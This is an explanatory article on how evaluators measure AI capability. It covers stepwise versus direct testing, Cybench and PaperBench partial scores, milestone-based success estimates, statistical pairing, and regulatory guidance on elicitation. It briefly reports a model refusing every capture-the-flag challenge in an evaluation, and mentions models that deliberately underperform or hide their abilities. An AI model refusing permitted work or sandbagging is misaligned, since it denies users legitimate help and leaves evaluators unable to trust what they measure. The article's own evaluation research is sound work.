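There is some evidence of a similar loss in capability. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that chains of model calls can lose up to 40 points of accuracy when passing work from one call to the next. The largest losses occur when later calls do not see the original question, a stricter arrangement than is common in practice. The paper also cites a 2023 comparison in which a Claude-family model averaged 86.0% on four question-answering tasks with an ordinary chain of thought, 85.6% when it wrote and answered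 sub-questions in one context, and 81.8% when it answered each sub-question in a new context. The loss of about 4 points from using new contexts is close to the difference between one call and separate calls for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Madhwal and colleagues' experiment.

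## How are long agent tasks scored in parts?

Evaluators also divide up long agent tasks, such as repairing a program or replicating a research paper, but often to measure progress and not to help the model. The simplest measure is the end-to-end score, the share of tasks that an agent completes, with no credit for parts. Evaluators learn little from this score when almost every agent fails or almost every agent succeeds. For example, an agent that fails at the first stage of every task scores 0%, and so does one that fails at the last stage, although the second may be close to finishing. Evaluators have therefore turned to scores for parts of a task, and some of these scores also involve helping the agent along the way.

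### Three scores from one benchmark

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) scored the same tasks with and without such help. Their benchmark has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises in which participants search a deliberately flawed computer system for a hidden string called the flag. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve them. For each challenge, Zhang and colleagues wrote a series of subtasks, which are questions with known answers. The last answer is always the flag.

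In unguided mode, the agent receives only the overall goal. In guided mode, it receives the subtasks one after another and may submit one answer to each. The two modes produce three scores:

| Score | Does the agent see the subtasks? | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided success | No | Finding the flag |
| Guided success | Yes | Finding the flag in the last subtask |
| Subtask score | Yes | The share of subtasks solved |

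In one guided Cybench run with five subtasks, GPT-4o got the second wrong and the other four right. The run counts as a full success on the guided measure and as 0.8 on the subtask score. The wrong answer did not stop GPT-4o from continuing, because the third question named the file it was supposed to find in the second. Cybench's subtasks can therefore reveal facts as well as a plan, unlike the sub-questions in Madhwal and colleagues' question-answering experiment.

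These are the results for one attempt per challenge, in percent:

| Model | Unguided success | Guided success | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 12.5 | 36.8 |
| o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
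| Llama 3 70B | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Guidance raised the success rate of four models, lowered it for three and left o1-preview's unchanged. But each of the three losses was only one challenge, or 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts with each of four scaffolds and kept the best result. In those eight comparisons, guidance raised six scores and lowered none.

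The two modes also had different step limits. An unguided agent could take 15 steps in total, while a guided one could take 5 per subtask. On a task with five subtasks, the guided agent had 25 steps in total but only 5 for finding the flag. The difference between the two success rates therefore reflects the step limits as well as the guidance.

Zhang and colleagues designed the subtask score to separate models that perform similarly on whole challenges, and it does. It also ranks them differently. o1-preview had the highest subtask score but found only 4 of the 40 flags unguided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 7. A model can evidently solve many subtasks without solving the ones it needs to find a flag in a single run.

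### The same benchmark two years later

By October 2026, the strongest agents were solving most of the whole challenges, and evaluators needed subtasks for the opposite reason. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, a paper on small models specialised for security, reports results from two ways of running Cybench:

| | Whole challenges | Guided subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 33 challenges | 171 subtasks from 40 challenges |
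| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Main limits | 300 interactions per attempt, $40 per challenge | 5 steps per subtask |
| Help | None | Subtasks in order, with the correct answer after each |
| Best result | 28 of 33 (85%), by alias3 | 96 of 171 (56.1%), by alias3-max |

On whole challenges, GPT-5.5 came close behind with 27. The best systems had risen from under 20% to over 80% in two years, and the test no longer showed which was better. On the subtasks, Mistral Large 4 scored 54.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.2%. The paper's own small model scored 21.1%, up from 7.6% before its specialised training.

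Guidance did not cause the drop from 85% to 56%. Mayoral-Vilches calls the two protocols "not comparable" because one counts whole challenges solved within three attempts and the other counts subtasks solved in a single attempt. The protocols also differ in their step limits, the help they give and the set of challenges they use. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

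Even within the guided protocol, the subtask score can barely change while the number of challenges solved in full rises. With extended thinking turned on, alias3-max solved 97 subtasks instead of 96 (56.7% instead of 56.1%), but it solved 17 of 40 challenges in full instead of 13. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 subtasks and 14 full challenges with or without it. Each setting was run only once, so the rise for alias3-max may be chance.

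Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the alias models at the top of both rankings. The company says it kept Cybench out of the training data. Some comparisons with other companies' models are still hard to interpret. The paper says that every model in the subtask comparison ran without extended thinking, but according to Anthropic, developers cannot turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5. The five-step limit can also largely determine a result. Kolibri-1, an open model from the German company Aleph Alpha, left 117 of the 171 subtasks unanswered when its steps ran out. The original scoring program found 4 correct answers in its transcripts, and a revised rule for locating the answer found 9.

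Whole challenges have become too easy even without large budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 Cybench challenges with a limit of $2.10 per run. They averaged three runs instead of keeping the best, although an agent could submit up to three answers in each. GPT-5.5 still solved 94.1%, with an average of about 21 tool calls. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every challenge before using a tool. A subtask score would not reveal its ability either, since it never started.

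### Credit for parts of a replication

An evaluator can also score the parts of a task without showing them to the agent. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications, but not the list of requirements used for scoring, so it still has to work out what to do.

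Starace and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each paper with one of its original authors. The guide is a tree that divides the replication into contributions, then smaller results, and finally requirements that a submission either meets or fails. The guides for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total. Each one checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Each branch's score is the average of the scores below it, weighted by importance rather than difficulty.

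An invented paper with two contributions shows what such a score can mean. The first contribution has twice the weight of the second, and each has one requirement of every type:

| | Code correct | Code ran | Results match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution (weight 2) | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Second contribution (weight 1) | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |

The overall score is (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) ÷ 3, or 56%, although the agent has not reproduced a single result. The best agent in the original tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* called this a 21 percent success rate in reproducing the papers' results. The figure is an average of partial scores, so "success rate" could mislead readers into thinking that the agent replicated about four of the 20 papers.

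The score also depends heavily on which parts earn credit. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code and never runs it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 13.2% on the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Starace and colleagues recommend the code-only version only as a rough first indication.

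Agents often stopped working long before their time ran out, so OpenAI tried a second design, IterativeAgent, which prevented the model from finishing early and told it to work in small steps. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*, this raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the original, freer design, so the switch changed which model came first. Because IterativeAgent made two changes at once, o1's gain may come more from the extra working time than from the small steps.

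Evaluators can avoid reading too much into partial credit by also reporting how often an agent gets every part right. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several phases, reports the share of correct decisions in each phase and the share of attempts with every graded decision correct. The two can differ widely because errors accumulate over the phases. The benchmark records three attempts per task, too few to establish a reliable success rate for any one task.

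### Multiplying the milestones

Partial scores describe progress, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities may need the probability that an agent completes the whole task, even if it never has. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) estimated this probability from milestones within the task.

Suppose an agent can complete a task only by reaching milestones M₁ to Mₖ in order, the last of which is the finished task. Some share of runs reach the first milestone, some share of those go on to the second, and so on. Multiplying these shares gives the success rate for the whole task:

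P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | M₁, …, Mₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that the agent has reached". With four milestones and rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004

Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 would reach the first milestone, 200 the second and 40 the third, and 4 would finish. An evaluator who did only 100 full runs would have a 67% chance of seeing no success. Only about 4 of those runs would reach the third milestone, so the evaluator would also learn little about the hardest part.

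Phuong and colleagues instead prepared a starting point for each milestone, with the earlier milestones already complete, and tested the agent from there. If the evaluator in the example tested each milestone 100 times this way, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for 100 full runs. Each run covers only part of the task, so the total cost can be similar.

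The method can estimate a success rate even when the agent fails every run. On a task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing, so ten failures give an average estimate of 1/12 for each milestone. The upper end of their 97.5% interval for the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Ruling out a higher rate with full runs alone would take about 10,000 failures in a row, so the 40 short runs support this figure only if multiplying the milestone rates is justified.

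The figure also applies to a single attempt, while a real agent may try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many tries the same 40 failures would allow before the chance of completing the task could exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each attempt at a milestone counts as one try. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is 185. If the agent keeps the milestones it has reached, the answer is only 10, because it then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row.

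### Where each milestone starts

Multiplying the rates is exact only if the agent does as well from a prepared starting point as it would after reaching that point itself. Phuong and colleagues used starting points that a human expert had completed. These contain none of the agent's own half-finished files, wrong assumptions or other mistakes, which make further mistakes more likely in a real run. If clean starts raised the last two rates in the example from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate would triple from 0.004 to 0.012. The estimate can also be too low, because an agent may find an expert's approach harder to continue than its own.

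In one test of the method, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It reached the first milestone in 7 of 100 runs, with poor solutions each time. The estimated success rate for the whole task depended heavily on the starting point for the second milestone. It was 0.1% when the agent started from those poor solutions and 4.3% when it started from an expert's solution. In 100 full runs, the agent succeeded once. That result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, a range too wide to show which estimate was closer.

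Højmark and colleagues (2024), cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that estimates based on milestones can also understate an agent's end-to-end success rate. Many tasks have more than one solution, so an agent may complete the milestones in another order, skip one, or use a method that the evaluator did not foresee.

The size of this error depends on what counts as success. In one of ten test tasks, GPT-4o had to follow a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. The milestone estimate of its success rate was 39%. This was fairly close to the true rate of 46% when success meant submitting every intermediate answer in order, but GPT-4o reached the correct final answer in 79% of full runs. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. An upper limit calculated from milestones is therefore unreliable for a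 task that an agent could complete without following them.

### Paying for help

When an agent failed a milestone every time, Phuong and colleagues let an expert help it and measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model produces several possible next actions, and software removes duplicates and lists the rest from most to least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. Picking the action at position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, a unit of information, and corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)):

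| Position picked | Cost in bits | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1/110 |

To score the whole task, the evaluator adds the bits or multiplies the probabilities across the steps. If the expert picks positions 1, 3 and 1 over three steps, the help totals 5.6 bits, and the estimated chance of success without help is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

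In tests on the same ten tasks, these estimates had little relation to how often agents succeeded by themselves. One task only required the agent to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of unaided runs, but the expert method estimated its chance of success at 0.4%. The formula counts at least one bit for every step, even a trivial one, so a long, easy task can look as hard as a short, difficult one. Eight steps at one bit each are enough to reduce the estimate to 1/256, or 0.4%.

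Alternatively, the expert can count how many of the proposed actions would make progress, then continue from the best one. If all ten would, the step barely lowers the estimate. This version gave 98% for the doubling task, and its estimates were generally much closer to the real success rates. But it still gave 24% for a task that the agent completed 58% of the time, possibly because an action that makes no immediate progress counts as a permanent failure.

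Some newer evaluations instead deduct points for help. Besides Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues used BOTS v1, a set of 31 questions from a competition in investigating security incidents. After each wrong answer, the agent receives the next available hint, and hints reduce the points it gets for a later correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually answered 97.8% of the questions correctly but earned only 91.4% of the points, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96.8% correctly and earned 93.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol must have lost more points to hints or missed questions that were worth more.

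Agents lose no points for some of the help they receive. For 23 of the 31 questions, every agent received background from earlier parts of the case. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test closer to continuing an investigation than to starting one. They also found that some models could answer many of the questions without any tools, probably because the competition has been public for years. A high score may therefore partly reflect memory.

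## What does the gap between the two scores show about a model's ability?

Two average scores do not show which items a model got right. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 200 items in a direct test and in a stepwise test, then counts the results item by item:

| | Right with steps | Wrong with steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in the direct test** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Wrong in the direct test** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
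| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model scored 60% directly and 70% with steps. With steps, it correctly answered 40 items it had missed directly, but missed 20 it had answered correctly. The two scores show only the net gain of 20 items, which could also have come from 20 gains and no losses, or from 60 gains and 40 losses.

A small gap can also hide large changes in practice. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave models several equivalent wordings of each question and measured the share that a model answered correctly. Across six sizes of Qwen3, turning thinking on lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, but the share answered correctly rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%. Some of these changes are small, since a different result on a single wording changes the share.

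Because both tests use the same items, the evaluator can make a paired comparison, which counts each gain as +1, each loss as −1 and each unchanged item as 0. With c gains and b losses among n items, the average difference d and its standard error are:

d = (c − b) ÷ n = (40 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.10

SE = √{[(b + c) ÷ n − d²] ÷ n} = √[(0.30 − 0.01) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.038

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 10 ± 7.5 points, so the steps probably raise accuracy on questions like these, but the gain could be anywhere from 2.5 to 17.5 points. The interval widens as more items change. It would be 10 ± 4.2 points with 20 gains and no losses, and 10 ± 9.7 with 60 gains and 40 losses. An evaluator who treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 200 items would get 10 ± 9.3 in all three cases.

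Pairing usually helps, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval's 164 questions, the gap between two typical models at about 50% accuracy must be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and about 8 with it. If the evaluator also averages many attempts at each question, 2 to 4 points are enough, because much of the uncertainty comes from models answering the same question differently on different attempts.

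### Changes that happen by chance

Some of the 60 items would have changed even if the evaluator had run the same test twice. To find out how many, the evaluator has to repeat both tests, because a model may be more consistent in one than in the other. Suppose a second direct run gives a different result on 40 items, and a second stepwise run on 32. If the model gets an item right with probability p directly and q with steps, two direct runs disagree on that item with probability 2p(1 − p), and two stepwise runs with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability:

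p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the two rerun rates, or 36 items out of 200. Chance therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 60 changed items, and the change of protocol for the other 24. Those 24 also indicate that the steps affected some items far more than others. If steps had raised the model's chances by 10 points on every item, (p − q)² would be 0.01, and the change of protocol would have added only 2 changed items.

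Real models vary between runs too. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times each. For 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, the result switched between pass and fail at least once. Total scores tend to vary more on small benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that almost 90% of its scores varied by less than 1 point over three runs, but that the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on a 100-question benchmark. Models can also answer more consistently on one test than on another with the same average score. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions about small tables more consistently than those about logical validity.

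The evaluator should run the repeats close together, since a company may change a model without notice. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected fewer impossible problems in a new run, and that the drop was larger than the spread among three earlier runs. The data could not show whether the model had changed or its results varied more than those three runs had revealed.

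Stepwise and direct prompts also differ in wording, which alone can change results. In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues sampled several answers to each of seven equivalent wordings of a question. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. On 200 items, those rates would mean about 13 and 34 differences. The experiment reworded the questions, not the instructions, but an evaluator can apply the same check by trying several direct prompts. If correctness differs as often between direct prompts as between direct and stepwise prompts, there is little reason to attribute the gap to the steps.

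The model got 160 of 200 items (80%) right under at least one protocol, but that figure includes the benefit of a second attempt. If reruns change as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, a second direct run would add 20 correct items, for a total of 70%, and a second stepwise run would add 16, for a total of 78%. Using both protocols therefore gains only 2 points over running the stepwise protocol twice. Even that gain may come from varying the prompt's wording. Faghih and colleagues found that five attempts spread over five wordings were more likely to include a right answer than five attempts at one wording, by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

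### Explaining the gains and losses

Lucky guesses can make a model appear to have lost an ability. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' direct answers to 200 four-option questions about water chemistry with the answers they reached by running a chemistry simulator. With the simulator, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 77 questions it had missed without it, but missed 24 of the 55 it had originally answered correctly. The study treats such losses as a drawback of using the tool, but most of those 55 answers may have been lucky guesses, since GPT-5.2's direct score was only 27.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

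The other figures fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 56% of those 55 items with the simulator, close to its 54% on all 200. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding figures were 86% and 84%. A correct direct answer therefore barely predicted whether the model would solve the item with the simulator. GPT-5.2 got the 24 lost items wrong with the simulator, but it may never have been able to answer them.

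Once the evaluator has allowed for chance, several explanations remain for each kind of change. The table lists tests that could help to separate them:

| Change | Possible explanation | Further test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from self-generated steps | The content of the steps led to the answer | Put irrelevant text of equal length in place of the steps | The gain disappears |
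| Gain from self-generated steps | Extra tokens gave the model more room to compute | The same | The gain remains |
| Gain from supplied steps | The model had the facts but lacked the plan | Ask each sub-question in isolation | The model answers them all correctly |
| Gain from supplied steps | The steps gave away some of the answers | Supply the steps without their answers | The gain disappears |
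| Loss | The direct answer came from a shortcut, such as memory | Write new questions of the same kind | The direct test loses its advantage |
| Loss | The ability does not pass through words | The same | The direct test keeps its advantage |
| Loss | The stepwise protocol was faulty | Correct the steps, the token limit or the missing information | The loss disappears |

A gain from steps the model wrote itself suggests an unused capability. For the test with irrelevant text, the evaluator should insert the text instead of asking the model to write it, because a model may include some reasoning in text it writes. The evaluator also has to check that the model answered directly in the original direct run. In the chemistry study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 8 output tokens per question in the direct condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 530 because it thinks by default. Opus 4.6's 4-point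 drop when told to reason step by step is therefore a difference between two stepwise tests.

Zhang, Qomi and colleagues also used step-by-step prompting as a control, to test whether models needed the simulator or only longer reasoning. Step-by-step prompting changed six models' scores by −4 to +8 points. With the simulator, five of the six scored 15 to 41.5 points above the better of their two scores without it. Longer reasoning did not produce a similar gain, so the models evidently needed the simulator's calculations.

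A gain from supplied steps is harder to interpret because the evaluator has done part of the work. In the question about the northernmost capital, the evaluator could ask each of the three sub-questions separately, with the correct countries or cities filled in. A model that gets all three right but fails the original question can produce the facts but not the steps that connect them. Before calling this a latent capability, the evaluator should also try telling the model to write its own sub-questions. The evaluator could also supply sub-questions about related facts that don't lead to the answer, to check whether any list helps by making the model write more.

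Removing answers from the steps can also remove information from the original question, as An and colleagues' placeholders probably did. The evaluator should therefore leave the question intact and remove only the information that the steps add. For Cybench, this would mean rewriting the subtask that names the file the agent was supposed to find.

Losses, where a model scores lower with steps, need the most care because their three possible explanations have different implications. If the model recalled the answers from memory, the direct score was too high. If its steps were faulty, the stepwise score was too low. If the ability does not depend on reasoning in words, both scores are accurate and the model does better without steps. Liu and colleagues generated new grammars for their experiment, so GPT-4o could not have memorised the answers it got right directly but wrong with steps. Placing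 irrelevant text between the question and the answer would be a useful control here too. If GPT-4o's accuracy also fell with that text, the cause would be the distance between question and answer rather than the explanation it wrote.

The 40 items that the model got wrong in both tests are the least informative about its ability. The model may lack a fact that neither test supplied, or it may have an ability that neither test brought out. The question may also be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong.

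### Having an ability without displaying it

Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that reliable success with some prompt doesn't mean a model can do a task, though evaluators often assume it does, because the model can succeed by coincidence. For example, if a prompt tells a model to answer "57" to any question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

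The philosophers Harding and Sharadin draw on an old idea about human abilities, that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, without assuming that models have intentions.

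One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "What is" with "What is the sum of" should not. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test, measures success on the rest, and repeats the procedure under other conditions. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish the ability, though the evidence is weaker if the evaluator had to discard most of the outputs.

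On this account, chain-of-thought prompting raises the probability that a model succeeds when it tries, but doesn't affect whether it tries. A model that fails when answering directly but succeeds when it generates its own steps therefore has the ability, though it may lack it in a particular application. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a perfect content filter, which would leave the model's general ability intact but prevent anyone from using it in the filtered application. An application that allows only immediate answers would have a similar effect on a model that needs to write out steps.

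The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a standard objection in the 1960s, that someone might succeed if they tried but be unable to try. Training might in theory stop a model from ever attempting a harmful task, yet the definition could still count the model as able to do it. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could amend the definition to require that some action available to the model would lead to success.

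A more serious problem for stepwise tests is that the definition allows too much help. Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy turn each question into a prompt in any way, so a correct list of sub-questions written by hand for every item would qualify. They recognise the danger of tailor-made conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, and expect to rule them out by testing whether the model is trying to answer the question. But a model that follows a list of sub-questions would pass that test. Its answer would change if the evaluator replaced "northernmost" with "southernmost" in the question and the list, but not if the evaluator only reworded them. The model would then count as able to answer the original question even though the evaluator had done the planning.

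One way to repair the definition would be to allow only strategies that someone could write without working on the individual items. This would permit a general instruction to break questions down but exclude a list written for one question. Harding and Sharadin suggest that software which chains model calls in complex ways creates a new model. Their suggestion would deal with some versions that use separate calls, but not with a list of sub-questions in a single prompt.

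The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies it to the problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, though poor control of their hands could explain this. In experiments that only require them to look, infants stare longer at objects that float without support, as if surprised.

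Removing a constraint can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Having to answer at once is a similar constraint on a language model, and letting the model write out steps removes it. Answer formats can be constraints too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

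The main weakness of the distinction between competence and performance is that it provides no rule for deciding which constraints are superficial. Chomsky's followers treat limited working memory as a constraint on performance, so on their view people can know the grammar of sentences that are too long for them to follow. By the same reasoning, the number of layers in a model limits only its performance in a direct test. But one could equally say that a model lacks the ability to do ten dependent calculations internally if it can only do them by writing them down. Without a rule, a defender of the model can blame every failure on some constraint, and no result would count against the claim that the model has the competence. Firestone acknowledges that the distinction's status is debatable and defends it mainly as a tool for designing fair tests.

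### Why failure proves less than success

An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by finding one suitable protocol under which it reliably succeeds, but showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every protocol, including those nobody has thought of yet. If a model fails an item in all of 100 independent attempts with one prompt, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate with that prompt is below about 3%. That bound doesn't apply to other prompts, and adding one sentence to the prompt took text-davinci-002 from failing most of MultiArith to solving most of it. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would make a low score even weaker evidence of inability.

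A case from image recognition shows how hard it is to establish inability. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine did little or no better than chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone found that blurred vision, limited response options and a task designed for humans did not explain the difference between people and the networks. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, but conceded that some other test might still reveal the ability.

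Some researchers had suggested that such tasks require feedback connections, which these networks lacked. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. Kim and colleagues' nine networks may still have been unable to learn to compare shapes, but the finding shows the risk of inferring a limit on a whole class of systems from the failures of a few.

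Correct answers are also limited evidence of ability, because a random sample of questions can be used to estimate how often a model is right on questions of that kind, but not to establish that it is always right. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that for tasks with a strict rule, such as arithmetic, an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot in general rule out a small set of errors without a very large number of tests. For example, there are 810,000 ways to choose two three-digit numbers to multiply. If a model gets 810 of them wrong, its error rate is 0.1%, and a random test of 200 questions has an 82% chance of missing every error.

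An evaluator can still test whether a model lacks an ability by removing possible constraints one at a time. The case for inability is stronger if the model fails with self-generated steps, with a correct plan and with a generous token limit, and also fails the subtasks in isolation. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model succeeds after a small amount of further training, it probably had the ability already, and that the computing power needed could measure how hard the ability was to bring out. If the model still fails after such training, that is weaker evidence of inability, since different examples or a different training method might have worked.

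## How do evaluators decide which test to run?

Ruling out every constraint on a model takes a long time. Most evaluators don't need to, because they want to make a narrower claim than that the model has or lacks an ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to settle the purpose of an evaluation first, since it affects which benchmark they choose and how they score and report the results. Four kinds of claim are common, and they call for different tests:

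| What the evaluator wants to claim | Suitable test | Misleading test |
|---|---|---|
| A capable user could get this much out of the model | The strongest protocol such a user could manage, usually stepwise | A direct test alone |
| The model usually performs this well in a product | The product's own prompt, settings and tools | The best of many attempts, or steps that no customer would supply |
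| One model is better than another | The same items and scoring, with equal effort spent on each model | Scores from protocols of different strength |
| The model can do this without help | Self-generated steps, or a direct test if written reasoning counts as help | Supplied steps |

Direct elicitation sometimes works better than stepwise elicitation. GPT-4o, for example, did far better on Liu and colleagues' artificial grammars when it answered directly, so a user who tried both methods would have settled on direct answers. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model could perform for such a user has to try both too.

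To support a claim about everyday performance, a test should resemble the product. A direct score will probably be too low if the product reasons before it replies, and a stepwise score may be too high if the product runs with reasoning turned off to save time. An average over attempts is usually the right summary, because a customer normally sees only one reply. The Network recommends elicitation experiments even for these claims, to make sure the measured performance matches what the model does in practice.

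"Without help" can mean without a person's plan or without any written working. The model can fairly write its own steps under the first meaning, but the second requires a direct test. A direct test can help predict how a model will do when it has to reply immediately, or show how much it can work out without writing reasoning that a person could check. Steps supplied by a person make the result misleading under either meaning, although they can help show where a model gets stuck.

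### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on these choices is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST calls the draft's practices preliminary. The Network based its own guidance on AI 800-2 and still linked to the initial draft in July 2026.

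The Network bases its three principles for designing a protocol on that draft. Results should be comparable between models or over time, test conditions should reflect real use as far as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost. These principles can conflict. For example, using each product's own settings makes a test more realistic but the products harder to compare.

To deal with this conflict, the Network separates how models produce answers from how evaluators score them. The scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model, but how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Consistent scoring is also useful when comparing protocols. For example, in the question about the northernmost capital, an evaluator who accepts "Berlin" after supplied steps should also accept it in the direct test.

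Reasoning effort is one setting that evaluators can vary. The Network asks them to choose a level that suits their purpose and to report it with the score. Its guidance does not cover agent tests, which raise further questions about scaffolds and test environments, but many of the same practices apply to them.

The UK AI Security Institute is more concerned with finding the upper limit of a model's abilities. In its protocol, it asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should also try every prompting technique that might improve performance, including chain of thought, and report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The direct test is the natural baseline in a study of written steps.

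The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses the same concern for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies that sign it commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by one that hides its abilities. They also commit to giving evaluation teams enough time, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

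Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of companies with the most advanced models.

### Dividing the items

An evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests them on 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 58% on average. The real inflation would be smaller because the prompts are tested on the same items, so their errors tend to be correlated. Testing the chosen prompt on new items removes the inflation.

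The Network therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no items in common. The evaluator uses 2 to 5 items to explore the model's behaviour by hand, 70 to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.

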